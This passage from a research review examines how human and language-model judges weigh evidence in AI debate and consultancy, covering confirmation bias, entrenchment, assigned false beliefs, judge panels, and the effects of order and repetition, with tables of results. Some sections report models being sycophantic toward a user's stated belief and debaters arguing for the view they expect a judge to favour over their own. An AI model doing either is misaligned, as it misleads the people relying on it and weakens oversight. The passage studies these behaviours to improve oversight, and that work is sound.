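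Li and Rui suspect that training encourages this kind of neglect. Developers often train a reward model, which scores answers, on pairs in which people preferred one answer to the other. For each pair, the reward model tries to minimise

−log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding the same amount to every score changes nothing, so the reward model never has to learn what share of answers is good. Li and Rui think that a language model trained on such rewards learns to look for distinguishing features, while worked mathematics problems teach it to apply Bayes' rule when a question looks like an exercise. They did not test this explanation, and every model in their experiments had already gone through instruction training, which left them no untrained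 model for comparison.

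## Do model judges favour what they already believe?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In a debate, it could lead a judge with a mistaken opinion to discount the honest debater's case. The evidence on model judges is mixed. Judges told to hold a false belief mostly kept it through a debate, but judges without such instructions gave up their own mistaken beliefs much more readily.

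### Confirmation bias in people

In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) had 24 supporters and 24 opponents of the death penalty read about two studies. One suggested that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Both groups rated the study that supported their view as better conducted and more convincing. Afterwards, supporters reported being more strongly in favour and opponents more strongly against. It can be reasonable to suspect a flaw in a study that contradicts a well-founded belief, but a study discounted for that reason shouldn't make the belief stronger.

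Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, modelled a reasoner who follows Bayes' theorem but sometimes misreads evidence against their current belief as evidence for it. Suppose the chips come from Edwards's mostly red urn, and a person who leans toward the mostly blue one mistakes 40% of the red chips for blue. That person will see blue 58% of the time (the 30% of chips that are blue, plus 40% of the 70% that are red), so their confidence in the wrong urn will tend to grow with every draw. If people who misread chips this way started from even odds, about 13% would end up almost certain of the wrong urn, however many chips they saw. A conservative reasoner would learn slowly but still settle on the right urn, because they underweight all evidence equally.

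People who check an AI's work can also grow surer of its mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer to each question and then researched it online. Half also received questions from GPT-4 meant to help them check its argument. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when these were wrong, and the extra guidance gave no overall advantage. A correct reasoner's confidence in wrong answers would fall, on average, after useful research.

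The cause could be confirmation bias or automation bias (a tendency to trust machines too much). Deferring to a system that is usually right can also be a good strategy. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, GPT-3.5 alone was right on 75% of questions, while people who could talk to it were right on only 69%. But an evaluator who defers provides no oversight, because their approval adds nothing to the system's answer.

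### Do beliefs drift in the direction they already lean?

A reasoner who can predict that it will be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. The updates of a Bayesian with accurate expectations are therefore unpredictable from its current belief, a property that statisticians call the martingale property. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test for it with a regression across many questions:

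change in belief = constant + M × prior belief + error

The slope M is the martingale score, which is zero for a correct reasoner and positive for an entrenched one. With a score of 0.07, each step of reasoning widens the gap between a belief of 90% and a belief of 10% by 5.6 percentage points.

He and colleagues applied the score to forecasting questions, opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and conference papers. The conference papers are a judging task, in which a model reads the abstract and the reviewers' arguments and decides whether to accept the paper. In each setting, a model either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o, as an independent observer, then read the transcript and gave its own probability after each step. The table shows the scores from runs without a system prompt, and an asterisk marks a score significantly different from zero.

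| Model | Forecasts, alone | Forecasts, debate | Opinions, alone | Opinions, debate | Papers, alone | Papers, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | −0.044 | 0.067* | 0.094 | 0.073* | 0.189* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.021* | 0.056 | 0.050* | 0.085 | 0.068* | 0.037 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.034* | −0.093 | 0.116* | 0.074 | 0.103* | 0.134 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076* | −0.020 | 0.121* | 0.097 | 0.101* | 0.088 |
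| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035* | 0.008 | 0.142* | 0.090 | 0.089* | 0.117 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018* | 0.010 | 0.104* | 0.110* | 0.082* | 0.175* |

When models reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt had positive scores. The prompt made little difference to the average score, which was 0.072 when models were told to consider that they might be wrong, 0.075 without a system prompt, and 0.082 when they were told to argue only for their existing belief. Oddly, all three negative scores came from this last prompt, on the conference papers.

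He and colleagues conclude from a regression over all settings that debate reduces entrenchment. The reduction is clearest for forecasts, where no entrenchment score under debate differed significantly from zero. But for the conference papers, the score was higher under debate than for a model reasoning alone in 13 of 18 comparisons.

Positive scores were associated with worse forecasts. At a score of zero, forecasts were slightly better than always answering 50%, but at 0.04 they were worse than that baseline. He and colleagues did not find this association for the conference papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

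Random errors in measuring beliefs push the score down, so they can't explain these results. But GPT-4o could see the whole transcript when it made its estimates. If the end of the argument influenced its early estimates, the score would rise. Two human readers and three other models gave estimates that correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.72 to 0.88, but they worked from the same kind of transcript. A judge that updated its belief too little on early arguments would also get a positive score, since later arguments would tend to move its belief further in the same direction.

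These scores have the opposite sign to those from the biochemical experiments, where models received new laboratory results each round and overreacted. A model reasoning alone receives no new information, so any drift comes from its own text.

### How people with false beliefs judge debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on judging in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They analysed 507 judgments by humans and more than 75,000 by models, on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Judges had a general belief about a subject, such as whether humans have built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then answered a more specific question. In this example, they decided whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded exploratory research and concluded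 that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks that no such aircraft exists will tend to choose the second answer, which is false.

Each human judge went through the following steps:

1. The judge chose between two general statements about the subject, which sorted judges into those with a true and those with a false general belief.
2. The judge chose between two specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
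3. The judge read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, or questioned a single copy as a consultant.
4. The judge answered again.

In a variant, the last question concerned a different specific point on the same subject, to see whether what judges learned would carry over.

| Procedure | Judges | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
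| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |

Only the 16-point gain from debate was statistically significant. Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

The accuracy of human judges with a false general belief rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, and that of judges with a true one rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Raw gains are a poor test of confirmation bias because the first group had more wrong answers to correct. The percentages imply that debate corrected 13 of the first group's 36 wrong answers (36%) and 6 of the second group's 18 (33%). Confirmation bias should have made the first group less likely to correct their answers, but there is no sign of that, although the numbers are small. More than half of the judges with a false belief still chose the wrong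 statement after the debate.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied COVID-19, a subject on which people have firmer views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about it and 34 sceptics, who judged specific factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies with GPT-4o. Debate raised accuracy about equally in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among people with mainstream beliefs and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy in the mainstream group from 63.4% to 56.0% and raised it among sceptics from 59.3% to 64.3%.

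The judges in these experiments often changed their answers. Judges who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one, and judges who started with the right answer switched 51% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Debate corrected fewer wrong answers when judges were more confident in them. It corrected 62% of those held with low confidence, 50% of those held with moderate confidence and 33% of those held with strong confidence. That pattern alone doesn't show bias, because a Bayesian with a stronger prior also needs more evidence to change its answer.

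### Model judges with an assigned belief

Models already knew most of the answers in Carro and colleagues' dataset, so few would have started with a false belief. The researchers therefore assigned the models beliefs in the system prompt. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the true general belief and once with the false one. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the reported percentages.

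| Judge | Assigned belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 12 of 17 | 8 of 181 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | True | 86.4% | 99.5% | 26 of 27 | 0 of 171 |
| GPT-5.2 | False | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6 of 165 | 28 of 33 |
| GPT-4o | True | 89.9% | 94.9% | 14 of 20 | 4 of 178 |
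| GPT-4o | False | 17.7% | 26.8% | 42 of 163 | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | True | 97.0% | 100% | 6 of 6 | 0 of 192 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | False | 3.5% | 20.2% | 40 of 191 | 7 of 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | True | 99.0% | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0 of 196 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | False | 6.1% | 7.6% | 12 of 186 | 9 of 12 |

GPT-5.2 polarised much as the readers of the death penalty studies had. The same transcripts made it more accurate when it started with a true belief and less accurate when it started with a false one. Claude's accuracy moved in the same directions, but neither change was significant on its own. Both changes were significant when the final question concerned a related point. Claude's accuracy on that question rose from 88.9% to 96.5% with a true belief and fell from 14.6% to 5.6% with a false one.

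GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with debate whichever belief they were assigned, so debate can correct a model that has been assigned a false belief. But when Gemini was assigned a false belief, it corrected only about a fifth of its wrong answers and abandoned all seven of its right ones.

The judges may have lost these correct answers by reasoning consistently from a false belief, rather than by misreading the evidence. The rules required each debater to argue from one of the two general beliefs, so a debate about flight policy also revealed which specific statement assumed that supersonic aircraft exist. A judge that was convinced they don't exist, and had picked the true statement without noticing the assumption, should then switch to the false one.

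In panels of model judges, confidence was also about 10 points higher for answers that agreed with the assigned belief, after allowing for correctness, but only 3.5 points higher for correct answers. People's confidence was a better guide to whether they were right. Those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% overall.

### Is an assigned belief a real prior?

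A judge given a belief in its system prompt may treat that belief as an instruction to follow. Carro and colleagues used the system prompt to tell judges to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". After the debate, they told judges to take their earlier belief into account and not to rely on general knowledge, but allowed them to change their minds if the arguments were strong enough. They acknowledge that judges may have interpreted these instructions as contradictory, and that part of the result may reflect how each model resolved the conflict.

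The best check is to see how the same models treated their own mistakes, when nobody had assigned them a belief.

| Judge without an assigned belief | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 | 17 of 162 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 | 2 of 168 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 | 11 of 171 |
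| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 | 11 of 180 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 | 0 of 184 |

Together, the five models corrected 37% of their own wrong answers, but 13% when they had been assigned a false belief. The human judges corrected 35%. The comparison isn't exact, because a model's own mistakes probably fall on questions where it was unsure. But it suggests that most of the stubbornness came from the instructions. Claude was instead too easily persuaded, losing more right answers than it gained, although its decline fell just short of significance.

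However, a single consultant could move Claude away from its assigned belief, whether true or false, so the assigned beliefs were not simply rules that the judges had to follow. When Claude questioned a consultant instead of reading a debate, under the same system prompt, its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one, and both changes were significant.

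Carro and colleagues also tried to induce beliefs without stating them. In three small open models, they found the direction in the internal activations that separated answers in character, for example as a nervous flyer with little scientific training, from the model's usual answers. They kept the activations from falling below a set level along that direction. With a character meant to hold false beliefs, accuracy went from 65.7% before the debates to 63.3% after them for Llama-3.1-8B, from 63.1% to 54.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 23.1% to 34.7% for Gemma-3-4B. When the prompt stated the false belief instead, Qwen's accuracy fell from 44.7% to 13.5%. These results only weakly support the objection, because the method barely changed what Llama and Qwen believed, and the order of the arguments strongly affected all three models.

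Personas are a milder way of assigning beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of each person in their human study and had it judge the same claims. After debates, these judges were right 77.3% of the time, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8% and the human judges 70.1%. These figures combine mainstream and sceptical personas, so they don't show how much a sceptical persona resisted correction. The personas also did not make GPT-4o's judgments of debates closer to those of the people it was imitating, since it agreed with them on 66.1% of claims with a persona and 67.9% without.

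So the experiments are better evidence of how model judges handle a false premise in their instructions than of how they treat opinions from training. How they handle false premises still matters, because developers give judges instructions and background, and some of that will be wrong.

### Panels of judges

If judges make different mistakes, combining their verdicts should help. Carro and colleagues sorted human judges who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Some of these voters came from a part of the experiment in which participants then discussed the case in a chat room. Across all participants in that part, the debate had raised accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. The discussion left accuracy at 62.2% but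 raised average confidence from 66 to 71.

Panels of model judges did worse. In the panels of three, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were assigned one belief and the third was assigned the other.

| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude, majority vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | no discussion |
| Three copies of Claude, vote weighted by confidence | 52.5% | 55.3% | no discussion |
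| Three copies of Claude, free discussion | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Three copies of Claude, required to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Seven copies of Claude, free discussion | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three varied judges, free discussion | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Seven varied judges, free discussion | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

Average accuracy was near 50% because, by design, half of the panels had a majority with the false belief. A majority vote was right 95% of the time when most judges had the true belief and 12% of the time when most had the false one. Voting can't remove an error that most of the voters share. Panels of seven judges weren't significantly more accurate than panels of three under any procedure.

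Discussion moved judges towards the majority's answer. In panels of three copies of Claude that were not required to agree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. Requiring agreement raised the minority's figure to 54%, and accuracy fell mostly in panels where most judges had started with the right answer. Judges also seemed to give up right answers more easily than wrong ones. In panels of seven, judges who held the right answer but were in the minority dropped it 16.5% of the time, while judges who held a wrong answer switched to the right one 8.6% of the time.

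This pattern reversed, to 11.1% and 27.8%, in the varied panels, which mixed five models from three companies. Discussion significantly improved these panels' accuracy when they had seven judges. But each judge also had a different demographic persona, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of the personas.

### Favouring the user's belief

A judge may also show sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, which can look just like confirmation bias in a transcript. If a developer mentions that answer A looks right and the judge then picks A, the judge may have been sycophantic, treated the remark as evidence, or already favoured A.

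In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separate the first two explanations by changing who holds the belief. They asked models for the probability of an outcome given some evidence, then asked again after adding that a named stranger believed in the outcome, and again with "I believe" in place of the stranger. A rational model might treat a stranger's opinion as weak evidence, but nothing in the prompt suggests the user knows more than the stranger, so any extra movement toward the user counts as sycophancy. The models gave probabilities for how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable; they did not judge arguments. The table shows the average changes in log-odds.

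| Model | Effect of a stranger's belief | Extra effect when the belief is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

All the extra effects were statistically significant, but they varied widely in size. An effect of 1.16 moves a probability from 50% to 76%, and one of 0.07 moves it from 50% to 52%. GPT-4o mini responded far more to the opinion itself than to whose opinion it was, so comparing only its answers with and without the user's belief would have greatly overstated its sycophancy.

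Atwell and colleagues also compared the models' answers with the posteriors implied by their own priors and likelihoods. Sycophancy generally increased a model's error when the model had already moved too far toward the outcome, and generally reduced it when the model had moved too little, because the user's opinion happened to push it in the right direction. A sycophantic judge can therefore look more Bayesian than an independent one, at least when its users are right.

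The same method could help with the problem of assigned beliefs. Researchers could attribute the same false belief to the judge, to a stranger and to the user, and compare how often a debate corrects it in each case.

### Debaters who argue for the judge's view

A debater that knows what the judge believes can choose the side the judge favours. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether models do this on 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas. They first measured the views of four models, then told each model that the judge was a person likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive man who favoured vigilante justice. When asked which side they wanted to defend, the models often chose the judge's likely view over their own. They seldom abandoned their own view when the prompt didn't describe the judge.

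All four models won more often when they defended what they believed than when they argued against it. Yet when GPT-5 compared single arguments without being told which matched the debater's own view, it rated the ones that went against that view as clearer and more relevant. An argument's rated quality was therefore a poor guide to whether it would win.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, which decided these debates, had no persona and was told to be objective. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different debaters and arguments, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, and 78% of the time in consultancies. Random choices over the same numbers of verdicts would produce majorities of only about 58% to 64%. Carro and colleagues suggest that Haiku's prior beliefs played a substantial part. But some sides of a moral dilemma are easier to defend, and an unbiased judge would also choose those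 consistently. Asking Haiku for its opinion before each debate would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

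## Do the order, number and repetition of arguments change the verdict?

Debaters can try to sway a judge by putting their strongest argument first or last, adding weak arguments, or repeating a point. Independent pieces of evidence add up on the log-odds scale, so their order shouldn't matter. A weak argument for a claim should raise the claim's probability a little, and repeating an argument shouldn't change it. People break all of these rules, and so do many language models. But two recent models that reason before answering handled repetition almost perfectly when the prompt told them which reports shared a source.

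### An averaging judge and a double-counting judge

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and hears two independent arguments for the same claim. The first would justify a probability of 90% by itself (a likelihood ratio of 9), and the second would justify 60% (a ratio of 1.5). Together they justify odds of 13.5 to 1, or 93%. A judge that averages the two percentages instead falls from 90% after the first argument to 75% after the second, so the second argument hurts the debater even though it supports the claim.

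Averaging is a different error from conservatism. A conservative judge gives each argument too little weight but still adds the weights together, so a judge with a c of 0.32 would move from 67% to 70% on the same two arguments.

Suppose a debater has one argument with a likelihood ratio of 3, which justifies moving a judge from 50% to 75%. If the debater makes it three times in different words and the judge treats each version as new evidence, the ratios multiply to 27 and the judge reaches 96%.

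To avoid this error, a judge needs to know where the arguments came from. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that no fixed rule can combine reports correctly if it uses only their content and reliability. For example, suppose two reports agree and each has a 75% chance of being right. The correct combined probability is 75% if the second report is a copy of the first, but 90% if the two are independent. The content and reliability are the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer and be wrong in at least one.

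### Order, dilution and repetition in people

Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, proposed the best-known model of how order affects people. In one version, supporting evidence closes part of the gap between the current belief and 100%, and opposing evidence removes part of the current belief. Leaving out two constants for a person's sensitivity to each kind of evidence,

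after supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)

after opposing evidence: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

where s is the strength of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Suppose two opposing arguments each have a strength of 0.5 and the judge starts at 50%. If the supporting argument comes first, belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If it comes second, belief falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. The last argument wins because the first has given it more to work on. On the log-odds scale, two equal and opposite arguments would cancel.

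The model's other version covers tasks in which people estimate a quantity. Each new item moves belief part of the way toward the value it suggests, and a judge who always moves halfway is the averaging judge. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that later evidence would count for more when people revise their belief after each item, and that earlier evidence would count for more when they give a single answer at the end of a short, simple series. Debate experiments use both arrangements. The human judges in Michael and colleagues' story debates gave new probabilities after every round, while model judges usually read the finished transcript.

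Irrelevant information can also weaken a good case. In *The Dilution Effect*, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) found that people made less extreme predictions about a person when they read uninformative details along with the informative ones. Weak evidence for a claim can even make people believe it less. In *When Good Evidence Goes Bad*, Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman (2011) found that people who read a weak reason to expect a policy to succeed thought success less likely than people who read no reason.

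This can be sensible when the speaker is trying to persuade. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) point out in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* that a listener who expects a speaker to use the best evidence available can infer from a weak argument that there is nothing better. A debate judge can reasonably infer this about a debater who offers only weak arguments, but the inference is much less reasonable if the debater has already made a strong one.

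The standard experiment on repetition is *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from several reports, some of which drew on the same underlying signal. They had the information to correct for this overlap, and most could do the arithmetic. Many still treated the reports as independent and gave the shared signal too much weight. Directing their attention to the underlying signals greatly reduced the error, which suggests that the difficulty was in noticing the overlap.

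### Does order change a model's answers?

In an early test, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) had models continue a series of coin flips (*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*). If a reasoner ignores the order of the flips, its predictions should not drift on average, which is called the martingale property. Most models satisfied this property over short continuations but clearly deviated from it over longer ones.

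*LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) found that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, often gave different predictions when the same examples appeared in a different order. The paper traced the effect to the positional encoding, the part of a model that represents where each token stands in the text. The predictions were still closer to the Bayesian ones than to the raw frequencies in the examples, especially when there were few examples. Raw frequencies mislead most in that case. After one flip that lands heads, for example, they imply that the coin always lands heads.

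Chlon and colleagues measure how much order dependence adds to a model's log loss, rather than treating it as proof that the model isn't Bayesian. If a judge gives the right answer a probability of 60% in one order and 80% in the other, its average log loss is 0.367. Giving it 70% both times would reduce the loss to 0.357. Averaging over orders never increases the expected log loss, but the reduction here is small because most of the loss comes from the judge's uncertainty.

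The effect of order can be much larger when sources contradict each other. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short fictional scenarios in which two sources disagreed, for example about where something was, and asked each model to choose an answer. Swapping the order of the two reports moved Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 44 percentage points toward the report that came last, and InternVL3.5-14B's by 39 points toward the one that came first. The researchers varied the times of the reported events separately, so a preference for more recent events doesn't explain a preference for the last report.

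GPT-5.4 favoured the last report by 14 points, while Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-6 Sol showed almost no effect. The direction differed even within the Qwen3.5 family, where the smaller Qwen3.5-9B favoured the first report by 21 points. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's order effect fell from 42 points to 16, but Qwen3.5-9B's grew. A debater therefore could not assume that speaking first or last would help with an unfamiliar judge.

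One possible cause of recency, in models as in people, is giving earlier beliefs a weight below 1. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026), models had a distribution of initial answers to a problem before a tool or a user proposed an answer. On arithmetic problems, nine models gave their own prior odds a weight of 0.20 to 0.65. If a judge started at even odds and discounted its belief this much after every speech, and two opposing arguments each had a likelihood ratio of 9, the side that spoke last would end up at 68% with a weight of 0.65, and at 85% with a weight of 0.20. Kawada and Kellis found order effects when evidence arrived in sequence, and the combined evidence moved models less than the sum of each piece's separate effect.

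A discount on old beliefs can't explain a preference for whatever came first. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one web document on each side of a yes-or-no question. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that agreed with it came first. The other three models showed the same tendency. A model that reads everything at once also doesn't need to update document by document, so the discount may not apply.

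### Weak evidence after strong evidence

Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to judging in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They took trials from the records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, and split each into separate pieces of evidence. Six models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5, acted as the court, reading the evidence in three rounds and deciding after each whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction came first in one order and last in the other. A script released the evidence, so no debater argued either side.

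Conviction rates fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence, even when the prompt told the models to update by Bayes' rule. A judge that averages the evidence would behave the same way.

But so might a correct one. The ranking ran from evidence of guilt to evidence of innocence, so some of the late items may have favoured the defendant. Comparing the two orders is a better test, because by the third round both courts had read the same evidence and should have convicted equally often. Cheng and colleagues report significantly higher conviction rates when the prosecution's best evidence came first. But the rates they tabulate come from the first round, when the courts had read different evidence. GPT-5, for example, convicted in 87% of trials after reading the most incriminating third of the evidence and in 22% after reading the least incriminating third.

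Cheng and colleagues call the pattern a primacy bias, in which the court discounts late evidence that conflicts with its early commitment. This would explain a higher final conviction rate when the strong evidence came first. It fits poorly with the sharp fall, since a court that discounted late evidence would have kept convicting. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the order of evidence affects these models' verdicts, but it doesn't establish that they average the evidence. A test using only evidence of guilt would settle that, because any fall in the conviction rate after a weak item would then be an error.

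### Do models count the same evidence twice?

Shao and colleagues built problems that test double counting against an exact answer. In each problem, two sources issue three reports each. The models stated probabilities and did not judge arguments. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both reasoning briefly before answering, came within 0.1 percentage points of the correct posterior on all but one or two of 2,976 problems. They also correctly treated a paraphrase of an earlier report as a copy.

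Models that didn't reason first did much worse. When a source's three reports always shared the same error, and so were worth only one, Claude Haiku 5.5 weighted them like 2.9 independent reports, Qwen2.5-32B like 3.4 and Gemma-3-27B like 5.5. When both sources agree and the prior is 50%, the correct answer is 78%, but these weights would give answers between 97% and 99.9%. GPT-6 Luna most often just repeated the prior instead.

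Shao and colleagues tested a remedy, which was to tell models to use only the first report from each source. When the reports were pure repetition, this instruction cut Haiku's typical (root-mean-square) error from about 18 percentage points to 3. But when a source's reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly, and their typical error rose from almost nothing to 21 points. A vaguer note warning against both over-counting and under-counting did almost no harm but helped little. A developer who tells a judge to ignore repeated points therefore has to be sure that those points add no independent evidence.

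The prompts in this experiment labelled the source of each report and gave the exact correlation. A debate transcript does neither, so the judge must first notice that the reports overlap, which Enke and Zimmermann's participants had trouble doing. The scenarios used by Zhang and colleagues are somewhat closer to a debate, because they describe in words where each report came from. The table shows how many percentage points the models' choices moved toward a claim when its support changed in three successive steps.

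| Model | The same report appears again | A second speaker passes on the same record | The second speaker has a separate record instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 4.3 | 14.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |

The first two columns should contain zeros and the third should be positive. All six models responded most to the separate record, so none relied only on how often a point was made. Opus 4.7 came closest to doing so, since repetition and a second speaker together moved its estimate by 27 points, as much as the separate record did. GPT-6 Sol made the opposite error and lowered its estimate when a point was repeated.

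Two studies of question answering found stronger effects of repetition. Naphade gave four models up to ten documents that all contradicted their initial answer. The documents were either distinct or paraphrases of a single one. Paraphrases changed the answer in 70% to 77% of cases and distinct documents in 63% to 68%, and paraphrases changed it more often with every model. Counting each paraphrase as new evidence could explain why paraphrases worked as well as distinct documents, but not why they worked better. That difference may come from the quality of the writing, because a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from the web, most of them labelled weak in the dataset.

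Repetition also had less effect when the model had first read one document on each side, as it would in a debate. Distinct documents then affected Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases sometimes still had the larger effect on the smaller models.

In the other study, *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 open models chose between two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or object. They generally preferred facts from governments and newspapers to facts from individuals and social media users, but repeating the less credible source's version could reverse this preference. Both facts were equally plausible and neither source gave reasons, so the result may overstate how well repetition works against an opponent with a good argument.

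### Position, length and majority opinion in model judges

Researchers who study model judges usually change one feature of the prompt that should not matter and count how many verdicts stay the same. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Judging with Many Minds* with models that scored two answers to the same question. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one without improving it, or added a claim that most people preferred one of them. In some runs, the judge then discussed its verdict with a critic, another model that the prompt encouraged to disagree. The table shows the share of verdicts that stayed the same on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions.

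| Judge | Answers swapped | One answer lengthened | Majority opinion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B, alone | 77% | 74% | 73% |
| The same, after criticism from a copy of itself | 70% | 65% | 69% |
| The same, after criticism from DeepSeek-V3 | 59% | 64% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini, alone | 79% | 72% | 75% |
| The same, after criticism from a copy of itself | 67% | 64% | 67% |

All of these models are now old. Between a fifth and a quarter of their verdicts changed when the order of the answers was swapped, so on those questions an answer's position could decide whether it won.

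Not all of these changes reflect a bias toward a particular position. Ma and colleagues also asked the judges to reason about the question before seeing the answers. That adds no evidence and favours neither answer, yet it changed 20% of the first judge's verdicts and 17% of GPT-4o mini's. Many of the verdicts were apparently so close that any change to the prompt might have reversed them. A critic told to disagree would make them even less stable, so the drop after criticism may partly reflect noise rather than the amplified bias to which Ma and colleagues attribute it. Separating the two would require measuring how often a judge changes its verdict when the same prompt is run twice, and whether the changes mostly favour one position.

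Unlike position and length, the majority's opinion can be evidence. A judge should give weight to agreement among many people who formed their views independently, but if they all read the same review, their agreement is worth little more than one opinion. The added sentence gave no indication of which was the case, so some movement toward the majority was defensible, though no one can say exactly how much would have been correct.

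## Do larger models, longer reasoning and training remove the errors?

When a problem states every number needed, recent models that reason before answering make few errors, and with code they can solve problems too hard to work out by hand. Larger models tend to give more rational answers than smaller ones, and training can teach a model to update its probabilities on new evidence. But these experiments had models state probabilities, make recommendations or choose between options, and none had a model judge a debate, where the judge has to supply most of the numbers itself.

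### Size and model generation

Larger base models were more coherent in the tests by Imran and colleagues, and successive versions of ChatGPT did better with the bingo cages. Bini and colleagues looked for the same trend across a wider set of errors. They put 16 questions from psychology experiments to 12 models, 100 times each. They chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each of four families.

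Ten questions tested beliefs for errors such as base-rate neglect and neglect of sample size. On these questions, the stronger models were more rational. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and Gemini 1.0 Pro to two. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus each did so on eight, and Llama 3 70B on five.

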